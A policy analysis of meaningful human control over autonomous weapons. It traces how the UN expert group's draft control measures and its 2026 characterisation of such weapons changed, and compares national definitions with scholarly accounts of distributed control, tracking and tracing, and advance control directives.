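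An earlier rolling text included, among its measures for control, a requirement that states ensure a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December 2025 draft no longer contained this sentence, which Human Rights Watch quoted when it asked for the language to be restored. Acheson reports that the chair described his changes to that part of the text as streamlining to avoid duplication. That explanation has some merit for predictability, because the draft still required that people be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. No other measure in the list covered traceability or explainability.

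In March 2026 the campaigners proposed that if the words could not return to the part on control, they could go into the part on development and testing, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026). By July the draft included them among the measures for a weapon's whole life cycle. The move changed their role somewhat. Previously, a commander who used an unpredictable weapon failed to exercise control, whereas under the July draft states should establish predictability through development, testing and training before anyone uses the weapon. The ICRC did not think the move made the words less important, since it read them together with the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

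In August the chair removed the qualifier "adequately" and applied the terms to the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Türkiye and France both wanted a qualifier restored. Türkiye objected that no learning system can offer absolute predictability, and France said that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary". The draft of 3 September restored "adequately", but only before "reliable", and dropped "explainable".

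The United States wanted to delete the whole clause, and Israel agreed, objecting in particular that "traceable" set no precise standard. India had been willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but not with "traceable" or "explainable". Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the remaining text, and several of them regretted the loss of "explainable". The chair set the clause aside for more work. His summary of the adopted report mentioned none of the four terms.

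Critics raised two objections. Russia and the United Arab Emirates said that the terms had no agreed meaning. Australia said, more carefully, that the group was trying to use terms "that have separate technical meanings", according to the United Nations transcript. Definitions could solve this problem, as Nottingham University showed in four sentences, and Russia said it was ready to work on some. The United States made a more fundamental objection, arguing that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon and that any such measure should serve compliance with the rules on attacks. Switzerland replied by asking how anyone could assess collateral damage without being able to predict a weapon's effects. This is a good answer for predictability and reliability but a weaker one for explainability, because a commander can estimate civilian harm from test results without knowing how the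 software works. Explainability matters more after the strike, or when conditions differ from those of the tests and the commander has to work out whether the results still apply.

All of this depends on how good the tests are. The December draft called for "realistic simulations". The chair said he had adjusted the language over time so that nobody would test weapons on a battlefield, and his August amendments removed "realistic" because it was unclear what the word required. Ireland argued that purely virtual simulations would not be enough, and Australia and the ICRC also wanted to keep the word. Stop Killer Robots doubted that even realistic simulations would be enough. It argued that they can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons (those that always give the same output for the same input) will behave, and that more complex weapons could not be reliably tested this way. If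 that is right, the condition is hard to check for the more complex weapons, which cause the most worry.

### Stopping the weapon, and keeping it as people approved it

Whether people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" depends on whether they can spot a mistake and deliver the abort order before the weapon strikes. If a munition takes six seconds to dive onto its target, but the operator needs four seconds to see the mistake and the radio link takes three to deliver the order, the abort arrives a second late. Testers should measure these times with the link degraded, since jamming is common in war. A self-destruct timer, which the December draft allowed as an alternative, is much easier to certify, but it only limits how long the weapon stays dangerous and cannot call off a particular strike. The July draft kept a measure that Human Rights Watch described as the ability to deactivate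 or neutralise the weapon.

The ban on a weapon modifying itself protects every other condition. Limits on area and targets are of little use if the weapon can rewrite them in flight, and test results don't show how software will behave once it has learned something new. In principle, engineers can easily check for changes to the mission parameters by saving a copy at launch, comparing it with what the weapon holds afterwards, and treating any difference that no human entered as a breach.

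The December draft complicated this by saying that the system could not "significantly" modify its parameters without human intervention. Somebody then has to decide how much change is significant, and Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation were concerned about the word. Human Rights Watch understood the July draft to mean that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is not obviously any clearer.

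The clause stayed in the adopted report, but according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the clause does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection. This reading is harmless for navigation, since a weapon that flies around a storm has not changed its target. Self-protection is more troubling. If it includes firing on whatever threatens the weapon, one broad authorisation before launch could cover targets that nobody had in mind.

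Changes between missions raise a similar difficulty. The drafts called for a new legal review when an update had a "significant" or "substantial" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. New Zealand pointed out that a state might need a review just to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United States proposed that states instead review any update that could substantially change the circumstances in which they may lawfully use the weapon. Russia wanted no such clause because it thought the ordinary duty to review weapons already covered updates.

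### A minimum that depends on the weapon and its use

These conditions do not determine how much a person must do in each case. A radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts for vehicles near a town could both have a perimeter, a timer and good test results, but it would be odd to require the same human role for both.

Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that every attempt to find one formula for all weapons had been either too permissive or too strict. The Dutch government had proposed that commanders could exercise control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered this too permissive for a loitering weapon, since the conditions that justified its launch may change while it searches. Requiring a human to choose every target would be too strict, because it would rule out systems that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which defends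 against rockets and shells.

Their alternative is a set of if-then rules. The "if" part has three kinds of facts:

- what the mission is: whether it is defensive or offensive, whether people chose the targets in advance or the weapon looks for them, and whether there are humans in or among the targets
- where it takes place: above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are present and how fast the situation changes
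- how the weapon works: whether it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict

The "then" part sets the minimum human role, on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
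4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 apply by default to every weapon, and states may allow less human control only through written, internationally agreed exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome, and level 3 where people chose the targets at the planning stage and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. A South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North would also need level 3 or stricter, even though no civilians should be there, because somebody has to check whether a soldier is surrendering or wounded. Loitering counts as a compelling reason for levels 1 and 2. The weapon in the calculation above therefore could not search even 50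 km² by itself unless states had agreed on an exception.

A rule is acceptable under the scheme only if it serves all three purposes: enabling a human to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, making somebody answerable for unlawful strikes, and leaving decisions that affect people's lives to a moral agent.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, like "context-appropriate" control, allows the human role to vary. But the 2025 drafts would let each state work out for itself what the context required. The scheme solves this problem by fixing a starting point and requiring any state that wants less control to argue for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped this would also reassure military powers that feared for their existing defensive systems.

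The proposal is weak on measurement. It makes the level of human control depend on the setting, but sets no numerical threshold for how stable or how free of civilians an area has to be. The larger obstacle is political. States would have to agree on the strict default before they could negotiate exceptions to it, and a single objection in the CCW can prevent that agreement. If they did agree, the consensus rule would then protect the default, because a single objection could block an exception.

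### A baseline or a menu?

The Geneva texts contain no such scale, only the list of measures, which changed as follows.

| Condition | 2025 drafts | July 2026 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, area and duration | In the December draft | Kept | Kept in the chair's amendments |
| Cap on the number of engagements | In the December draft | Kept | Missing from the chair's amendments; an observer asked for its return |
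| Restriction to military objectives by nature | In May, according to the ICRC; only "military objects" in December | Dropped | The chair announced no change |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Part of control in an earlier draft; gone by December | Back, as life-cycle measures | "Explainable" removed on 3 September; the United States wanted to delete the clause |
| Ability to deactivate | In December, with self-destruction as an alternative | Kept | The chair announced no change |
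| No self-made changes to mission parameters | In December, for "significant" changes | Kept | In the adopted report, with Türkiye's reading on record |

Even a condition that stayed in the text might not bind states. Under the December draft, states "should" ensure control through the listed measures, "inter alia" (among other things). "Should" signals a recommendation. "Inter alia" allows a state to add measures, but a state could also use the phrase to argue that it had achieved control by other means and could skip some of those listed.

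When the chair circulated his revised draft on 3 September, Stop Killer Robots said the list could now be read as "an optional menu of measures", according to the United Nations transcript, and suspected that some delegations intended this. It wanted the measures to be a baseline that states must implement. It also objected to the words "as feasible", which had appeared in the paragraph on what people should consider when they exercise judgement. Sri Lanka asked the chair to delete them, arguing that they turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference" and that an armed force in intense fighting might excuse itself from monitoring its weapons by saying it was not feasible.

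The law on precautions in attack also uses the word "feasible", so the word is not in itself a loophole. It becomes one if a state can build a weapon that nobody can monitor and then argue that monitoring was not feasible. Requiring certain features at the design stage would close that loophole, which is one reason it matters whether the list is optional.

Türkiye's closing statement suggests that it is. It named six paragraphs of the report as examples of those that use "must", including the one on legal reviews but not the one with the control measures.

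The dispute over verbs reflected a disagreement about what the text was for. The United States wanted to tie each measure to an existing rule of IHL and objected to paragraphs that went further. Ireland answered that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling", and both Ireland and the ICRC pointed to a precedent within the CCW. Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, restates the general law and then adds technical requirements. Under its annex, at most 10% of remotely delivered antipersonnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and with a back-up mechanism no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons has no such figure for any of its conditions, so each state would still choose its own area, time limit and acceptable rate of error even if the list became binding as it stood.

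## How does the definition of an autonomous weapon move the line?

The control measures in the Geneva drafts apply only to weapons that count as lethal autonomous weapon systems. A government that dislikes a strict rule can therefore argue for a definition that excludes its own weapons instead of contesting the wording on control. But if the definition includes guided missiles that armed forces have used for decades, governments will want a control standard loose enough to permit them.

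*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020 by states and bodies such as NATO and the ICRC. By August 2020, thirty states had reportedly endorsed a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, but there was no agreement on which weapons it would cover.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In 2016 Britain told the Geneva meeting that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why". A Ministry of Defence definition from 2018 similarly required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time met that test, and in 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems were very unlikely to acquire such abilities. Britain could therefore say it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons while remaining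 free to make its weapons more and more autonomous. A House of Lords committee found the definition "out of step" with Britain's partners, whose definitions depended on whether a human intervenes.

Britain has since moved closer to them in practice. In 2022 it joined the United States and four other countries in a paper that tied autonomy to "the identification, selection, or engagement of a target", according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) by the law professor Aurel Sari. On 31 August 2026 its delegate in Geneva proposed edits to a text based on the same three functions.

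China's 2018 definition was narrower still. It listed five basic characteristics:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the device once it has started
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- learning that expands its capabilities beyond human expectations

A weapon with an off switch falls outside this category. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal under IHL, so banning the category would prohibit very little that was lawful before. China's armed forces had used a much wider definition in 2011, covering any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. In August 2026, China proposed another limit, asking the group to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations transcript.

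Other European definitions also excluded most real weapons. In 2016, France defined autonomous weapons as having no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command, and said that such weapons did not yet exist. The Dutch definition of 2017 covered weapons that select and engage targets in an attack that people cannot stop after launch. In August 2026, France accepted a broader draft from the chair. France argued that a weapon outside the definition would not be in a legal void because IHL would still apply. That is true, but the weapon would not be subject to any additional measures, such as a cap on operating time.

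The US Defense Department's 2012 definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation, with no further action from a "human operator", even if that operator can override it. The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change made no difference. The ICRC's 2026 definition also covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC wanted a definition that includes some existing weapons, so that people could study what makes them acceptable and apply the lessons to new ones. The United States, however, has argued in Geneva for excluding mines and some homing missiles.

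### The same gun under each definition

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. In automatic mode it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from an operator. Suppose a sailor watches the screen and can order it to stop.

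| Definition | Does the gun count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 and 2018 | No | It does not understand a commander's intent |
| France, 2016 | No | The crew supervises it |
| The Netherlands, 2017 | No | The sailor can stop it |
| Norway, 2017 | No | Norway left out highly automatic weapons that work within tight limits of space and time |
| China, 2018 | No | The sailor can stop it, it does not fire at everything, and it does not learn |
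| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Yes | It selects and engages targets by itself, and the override makes no difference |
| ICRC, 2016 and 2026 | Yes | It selects and engages targets without human intervention |
| China's proposal, August 2026 | No | Its main purpose is to destroy missiles, not to kill people |

According to Sari, Britain said in 2018 that the Phalanx could detect a target from parameters a person had set, but could not both detect and select one based on its own reasoning.

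A rule requiring human control would apply to the gun under the American and ICRC definitions, but not under the definitions that exclude it. Where the rule applied, governments would have to decide whether a sailor with a stop button has enough control.

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a definition should keep autonomy and control separate, because a weapon can be able to work without human intervention and still be under human control. The French and Chinese definitions count a weapon as autonomous only if humans don't control it. Under those definitions, requiring human control of autonomous weapons would amount to banning them, and a state could avoid the ban by adding a stop button.

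Taddeo and Blanchard also fault the American and ICRC definitions for not mentioning a weapon's capacity to adapt. A gun that follows fixed rules and one that keeps learning at sea both count as autonomous weapons, although the second is much harder to predict. This unpredictability is a reason to regulate learning, but not necessarily to include it in the definition. The GGE's drafts partly addressed the problem in their control measures, which limited the changes a weapon could make to its own mission parameters.

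### The characterisation of September 2026

Paragraph 25 of the GGE's September 2026 report characterises autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" three functions, "identifying, selecting, and engaging" a target, without its human operator intervening. The engagement must also be one that "results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, Sari considers this wording a mixed success. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counts the wording among the report's positive elements but regrets that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

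Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to the United Nations transcript. China had argued that without a design test the text might cover a device that only marks or lights up targets but could, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. In den Bosch replied with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. His example shows why a test based on purpose is unreliable. A state could also get around such a test by writing a suitable purpose into the design documents, whereas an inspector can check what a weapon is able to do.

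In the phrase "identifying, selecting, and engaging", the word "and" means that a weapon must be able to perform all three functions without human intervention to meet the definition. The group's 2019 conclusions used "or", so autonomy in any one function could have been enough. Some delegations that wanted "and" in 2025 cited the 2019 text as precedent, although Sari points out that it uses "or". Supporters of "and" feared that a broader text would restrict weapons already in lawful use. Opponents feared that a state could take a weapon out of the definition by leaving one function to a person.

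The verbs are also ambiguous. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates:

- detecting that an object is there
- confirming that it is the target somebody chose beforehand
- matching it to a target profile
- drawing up the profile before the mission
- classifying the object in law as a military objective

A radar-seeking munition matches signals to a profile but makes no legal classification. A government that insisted on the legal meaning of "identify" could argue that the munition does not identify anything and is therefore not autonomous.

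In May 2025 the chair tried to shorten the formula to "select and engage", on the understanding that selection includes identification. Some states objected that selection and identification are separate phases of targeting, and "identify" was back by December. Sari, writing about the draft of June 2026, prefers the shorter formula. He argues that even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target and write the profile, so neither function is ever fully automated. He would look instead at how much of the work people do before activation and how much they leave to the weapon.

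Several delegations would not accept the paragraph without a clearer reference to killing, and on 31 August the chair suggested adding "with lethal force". Panama asked whether a weapon that cost a civilian a limb would then fall outside the text. Russia preferred "with lethal consequences". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch replied that describing a result would be strange, because people learn only after using a weapon whether it has killed anyone. The adopted phrase, "results in loss of life", still describes a result.

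Read alone, it might exclude a weapon that only wounds people or wrecks vehicles. A separate subparagraph on the weapon's effects guards against that reading, and the chair told delegates to read the two together. He also recorded that "is capable of" applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon has to be able to kill but still counts when a particular strike kills nobody. This probably covers most weapons that can destroy a vehicle, but it may not cover cyber weapons or less-than-lethal weapons, which Belgium had wanted to keep in the text.

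The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which earlier drafts required the components to be and which Britain said had no understood definition. The chair presented the new words as a simpler way of saying the same thing, but Sari disagrees in the EJIL: Talk! post. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the earlier wording the station was not functionally integrated with the weapon. "Operating together" could describe a much looser arrangement. One radar might find a target, a computer at headquarters might process the data, and a launcher elsewhere might fire. The next attack might use a different radar. Nobody could then say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

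Together with "capable of", the phrase might extend to any sensor or computer that could contribute to such an attack. States' legal reviews of new weapons might then have to cover equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari doubts whether the group intended this breadth, though he does not think it is necessarily a flaw.

The same phrase affects decision-support systems, software that suggests targets to people but does not fire. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier draft would not cover them. Australia told delegates in August 2026 that the text was not meant to cover them. But if such software feeds targets straight to a weapon, the two are plainly operating together.

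### Targets that people have already chosen

The paragraph also deals with weapons whose users have picked the target. The draft that delegates discussed in August excluded a weapon from the characterisation if those planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. A human programming a set of potential targets was not enough to exclude it. The exclusion was meant for weapons such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft.

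The word "group" was difficult because if "all enemy tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, almost any autonomous weapon could fall outside the definition. Bangladesh and others therefore wanted "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each member. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but recorded the understanding that it refers only to a grouping people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people have chosen only a category, and the weapon determines which objects in it to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

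On 1 September, Norway gave examples of what would count as a specific group, according to the United Nations transcript. A convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road would count even if nobody had singled out each tank, but three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on its users' settings as on its type. A missile that homes in on one particular air-defence radar is not selecting its target. Sari notes that if the crew widens the search to let the missile attack any radar of that type in an area, it becomes much more like an autonomous loitering munition.

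Brazil and Ireland pointed out that a choice of target also goes out of date as a weapon operates. The chair proposed that people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement" for a weapon to fall outside the characterisation. Singapore replied that nobody knows exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. The understandings the chair recorded at the end of the session explain what a group is but do not mention how long a choice of target remains valid.

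The Phalanx in automatic mode appears to count as an autonomous weapon under the 2026 characterisation, because it performs all three functions and could kill the crew of an aircraft. Its operators have set criteria for incoming threats but have not chosen a particular missile. Czechia had asked for a text that would not automatically include air and missile defences that must react very quickly.

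If the sailor designates one missile for the gun to shoot down, the exclusion seems to apply, even though the gun's capabilities have not changed. The text combines a test of what a weapon can do with a test of what its users did in a particular attack. The chair's understandings do not cover cases where the two tests give different results. Governments may also dispute how much weight to give his remarks, since Türkiye stated for the record that the characterisation was descriptive and "without prejudice to future understandings".

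### A person who only presses the button

Suppose software on a drone marks a vehicle with a red box and waits for an operator to press a button before it fires. The operator has two seconds, sees little except the box, and presses the button every time. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that acts without human intervention, the state that owns the drone can argue that pressing the button is an intervention. The drone would then not be an autonomous weapon, and the rules on human control would not apply, even though the operator made no real decision.

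The July 2024 draft was meant to close this loophole. It described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after activation, and included weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* welcomed the clause as a defence against bad-faith interpretations. Under the clause, the drone with the red box would have counted as autonomous, and its owner would have had to satisfy the control measures.

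However, the clause was circular. It explained nominal input as operation "without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which was the same standard the draft set for the human role. A government would have had to decide whether people were exercising the judgement required by the rules on control before it could tell whether those rules covered the weapon. A state that considered two seconds appropriate in the context could have concluded that its drone was not autonomous. The clause might have been easier to test if it had specified what information the operator must receive, how long the operator must have to examine it, and whether refusing approval must prevent the strike.

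The draft that delegates debated in August 2026 no longer had the nominal-input clause. Some of them had raised the problem again at the March session, when discussing the requirement that a weapon perform all three functions. If "selecting" means giving final approval, a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals performs that function, and the weapon falls outside the definition. Sari calls this a valid concern. His broader meaning of "select" would help, because it also covers searching for the vehicle and matching it to a profile, both of which the software did. Somebody would still have to judge how much the operator contributed, which is hard to see from outside because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately.

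The exclusion for targets that people have chosen may widen the loophole. A government could argue that an operator who approves the vehicle in the red box has determined a specific target. One possible reply is the chair's statement that people must "have themselves determined" the targets, but he was explaining what counts as a group of targets, not how much thought a person must give to approving one.

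## Can people control a weapon without acting on it?

The operator who approves every vehicle in a red box acts on the weapon but hardly controls it. The United States has used a similar case in Geneva to argue that people can also control a weapon without acting on it. Its delegation told the GGE that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the statement and distinguishes two kinds of control. Direct control includes the power to override a machine, while indirect control is the level of trust people can have in how the machine performs. Under US policy, that trust comes from hardware and software testing, realistic trials, training and doctrine.

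Trust is not enough for control, though, since a passenger can have every reason to trust a train's brakes without controlling the train. Anyone who defends nonphysical control has to say what people must do before a strike for the strike to count as theirs. Heather Roff, who helped shape the original standard and wrote the 2016 briefing with Moyes, supports the idea of nonphysical control. In a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she has argued that Moyes's first version did not entail physical control over a weapon. For Roff, human control is the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

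### From the objective to the strike

Armed forces already have such structures. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that any analysis of meaningful human control should start from how they choose and attack targets. In the American version of this process, which a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide teaches phase by phase, people take six steps:

1. The commander sets the objectives and describes the situation the campaign should bring about.
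2. Analysts develop targets that would serve those objectives, and rank them.
3. Specialists work out which weapons could achieve the effect and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the results.

A pilot joins only at the fifth step. Ekelhof describes such a mission in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that gives the writer's own views and draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. An F-16 has to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the recommended weapons, the aim point, a weather forecast and an estimate that collateral damage will be low if the crew takes the planned precautions.

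The pilot then does surprisingly little in the cycle of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the compound means flying to coordinates. Fixing it would normally mean confirming that it is the right target, but the pilot can't see it through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the people who approved the target. A building doesn't need to be tracked. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done the legal work of the target step, and because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission again. To engage, the pilot flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests. The bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

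Ekelhof thinks the better question may be whether the military organisation has control over the critical decisions, not whether this pilot has meaningful control over the bomb. Many people make those decisions at different points, often before anyone has chosen a weapon, an arrangement Ekelhof calls "distributed control". The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* also considers earlier decisions, including those made while the weapon is being developed. In its scenario, an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public debate focuses on the operator. It argues that people should also ask about the developers, the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

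Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons. Roorda concluded that states could lawfully use them in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and humans kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons in the circumstances at the time.

The comparison with the F-16 is weak in one respect, however, because everyone in that chain was deciding about one compound at known coordinates. With an autonomous weapon, planners leave the exact time and place of each strike to sensors and target profiles, according to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). The same analysts and lawyers would approve a category of target, an area and a period, and none of them would have examined the object the weapon hits.

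Even with human pilots, the targeting process is less thorough when time is short. Ekelhof notes that a pilot sent against an unplanned target may not know what type of target it is. A weapon that searches for mobile launchers is closer to this case than to the compound example. A critic could also accept everything Ekelhof reports about the F-16 and conclude that pilots already have too little control.

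### When the scene changes after the decision

Approvals also go out of date. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares two archers. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the bullseye just as much, but shoots rashly and lacks the skill. Neither can affect the arrow once it is released, yet Devitt credits the expert with meaningful control and the novice with none. Devitt also holds that a person's degree of control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and its effects, and on what might happen in between.

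A simple model shows how these two factors combine. Suppose that relevant changes, meaning those that would have altered the decision, happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. A family might move into a building, or the soldiers might get off a bus. The chance that at least one such change has happened within t hours of the decision is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

These numbers are illustrative. Let λ be 0.1 per hour, or one relevant change every ten hours on average. The chance of a change is about 0.1% during the 40 seconds that a shell is in the air, and about 45% during the six hours that a munition loiters. In a busy town, λ might be 2 per hour. The chance would then be about 2% for the shell and 49% for a munition that loiters for twenty minutes.

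Launching later, launching from closer range, or capping flying time reduces t. Choosing a place and a type of target where little changes reduces λ. If a person checks the scene every hour and can call the weapon off, the chance that the scene has changed since the last check is at most about 9.5% when λ is 0.1 per hour. But that is direct control, and it needs a working radio link. The remaining option is to give the weapon sensors that can detect the change and software that then aborts the attack.

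The model is crude because nobody knows λ for most places, changes come in clusters, and an enemy may cause them on purpose. P also differs from the chance of an unlawful strike, since the weapon may strike early or never find a target. Still, the model shows why experience with existing weapons may be a poor guide to future ones. Sari points out that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. In such places, λ is low. He expects AI and better sensors to widen the range of targets and surroundings.

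People have usually excused errors of this kind. Devitt writes that if a child walks into a targeted building after the launch, people regard the death as terrible but not immoral, because the humans did their best with what they knew. A weapon that could detect the child and abort would seem to be an improvement. Devitt then imagines a weapon that calculates which corner of the building to hit to reduce the harm, and asks whether it would still be under meaningful human control, but leaves the question open.

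### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their answer on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If an agoraphobic sees good reason to go out and help somebody in the street but can't, the mechanism doesn't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

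One of their requirements, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It should correctly register facts such as whether there are children at the target, and then change its behaviour as the relevant people's reasons require. Correct test results are not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A target profile that worked for a similarly accidental reason could pass its trials and then fail in a new landscape.

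The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. The familiar example is a drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

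Neither condition requires anyone to be near the weapon or to act when it strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that people can exercise morally relevant control through technology and at a distance, and that the reasons a system tracks may be a designer's or legislator's instead of the operator's. But they say users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

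Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law, and uses it for an unlawful attack, has it under meaningful human control, because it serves the commander's own reasons and the commander is plainly to blame. A weapon can also be outside human control even though everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing then fails because no single person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

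That is a serious problem for distributed control, which spreads knowledge over many people. It is also why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find Roorda's confidence in existing procedures unsatisfactory. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. The list includes the presence of civilians, the chance that an enemy could tamper with the software, and whether the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately. A procedure that requires commanders to assess all this doesn't ensure that they are able to.

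In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robotic weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition if they began attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They left open whether future weapons could meet the condition. Better sensors or a simpler environment might make that possible. A driverless car that can't deal with cyclists may still be under control in a lane of its own, and similarly, a weapon may be under control in a stretch of desert or sea without civilians.

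The theory does not say how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count. Wood (2026) denies that a system has to track moral reasons at all. If a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous, an office thermostat does not respond to that reason, but on Wood's view the person who set it still controls it and has merely failed to think ahead. The law of war does not require weapons to respond to reasons either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat does track the reasons of the person who set it, as the unlawful weapon tracks its commander's. But that reply would make tracking a much weaker condition, which a crude weapon could meet if its user was content with crude results.

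### Writing the instructions in advance

If people can't rely on a weapon to recognise every relevant change, they can try to foresee the changes and write down what the weapon should do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this in an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military version is for periods when humans can't usefully intervene. For example, a defence against cyberattack may act too fast for them, and an undersea patrol may be too slow for anyone to stay alert.

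A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, who would run the mission in simulation. They would slow down a fast mission and speed up a slow one until people could follow each decision. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a radar-seeking loitering munition.

| Content of the directive | Invented entry |
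|---|---|
| Description of the weapon | Flies for up to six hours; receives radar signals but cannot detect people |
| Conditions it is fit for | Tested over desert and open sea; not tested near civilian airports |
| Authorised missions and limits | One strike on either of two types of air-defence radar, inside a marked 50 km² area, between 01:00 and 03:00 |
| Legal and policy framework | IHL, the national weapons review and the rules of engagement |
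| Commander's goals and attitude to risk | Clear the way for aircraft before dawn; lose the munition rather than attack a doubtful signal |
| Who is responsible for what | The manufacturer for signal matching; the commander for the area, hours and target list; the launch crew for entering them correctly |
| Safety procedures | If navigation fails or time runs out, disarm and ditch at sea |
| Damage and recovery | If it crashes on land, a named unit finds it and makes it safe |
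| Records | Before diving, transmit the matched signal, the position and the time |

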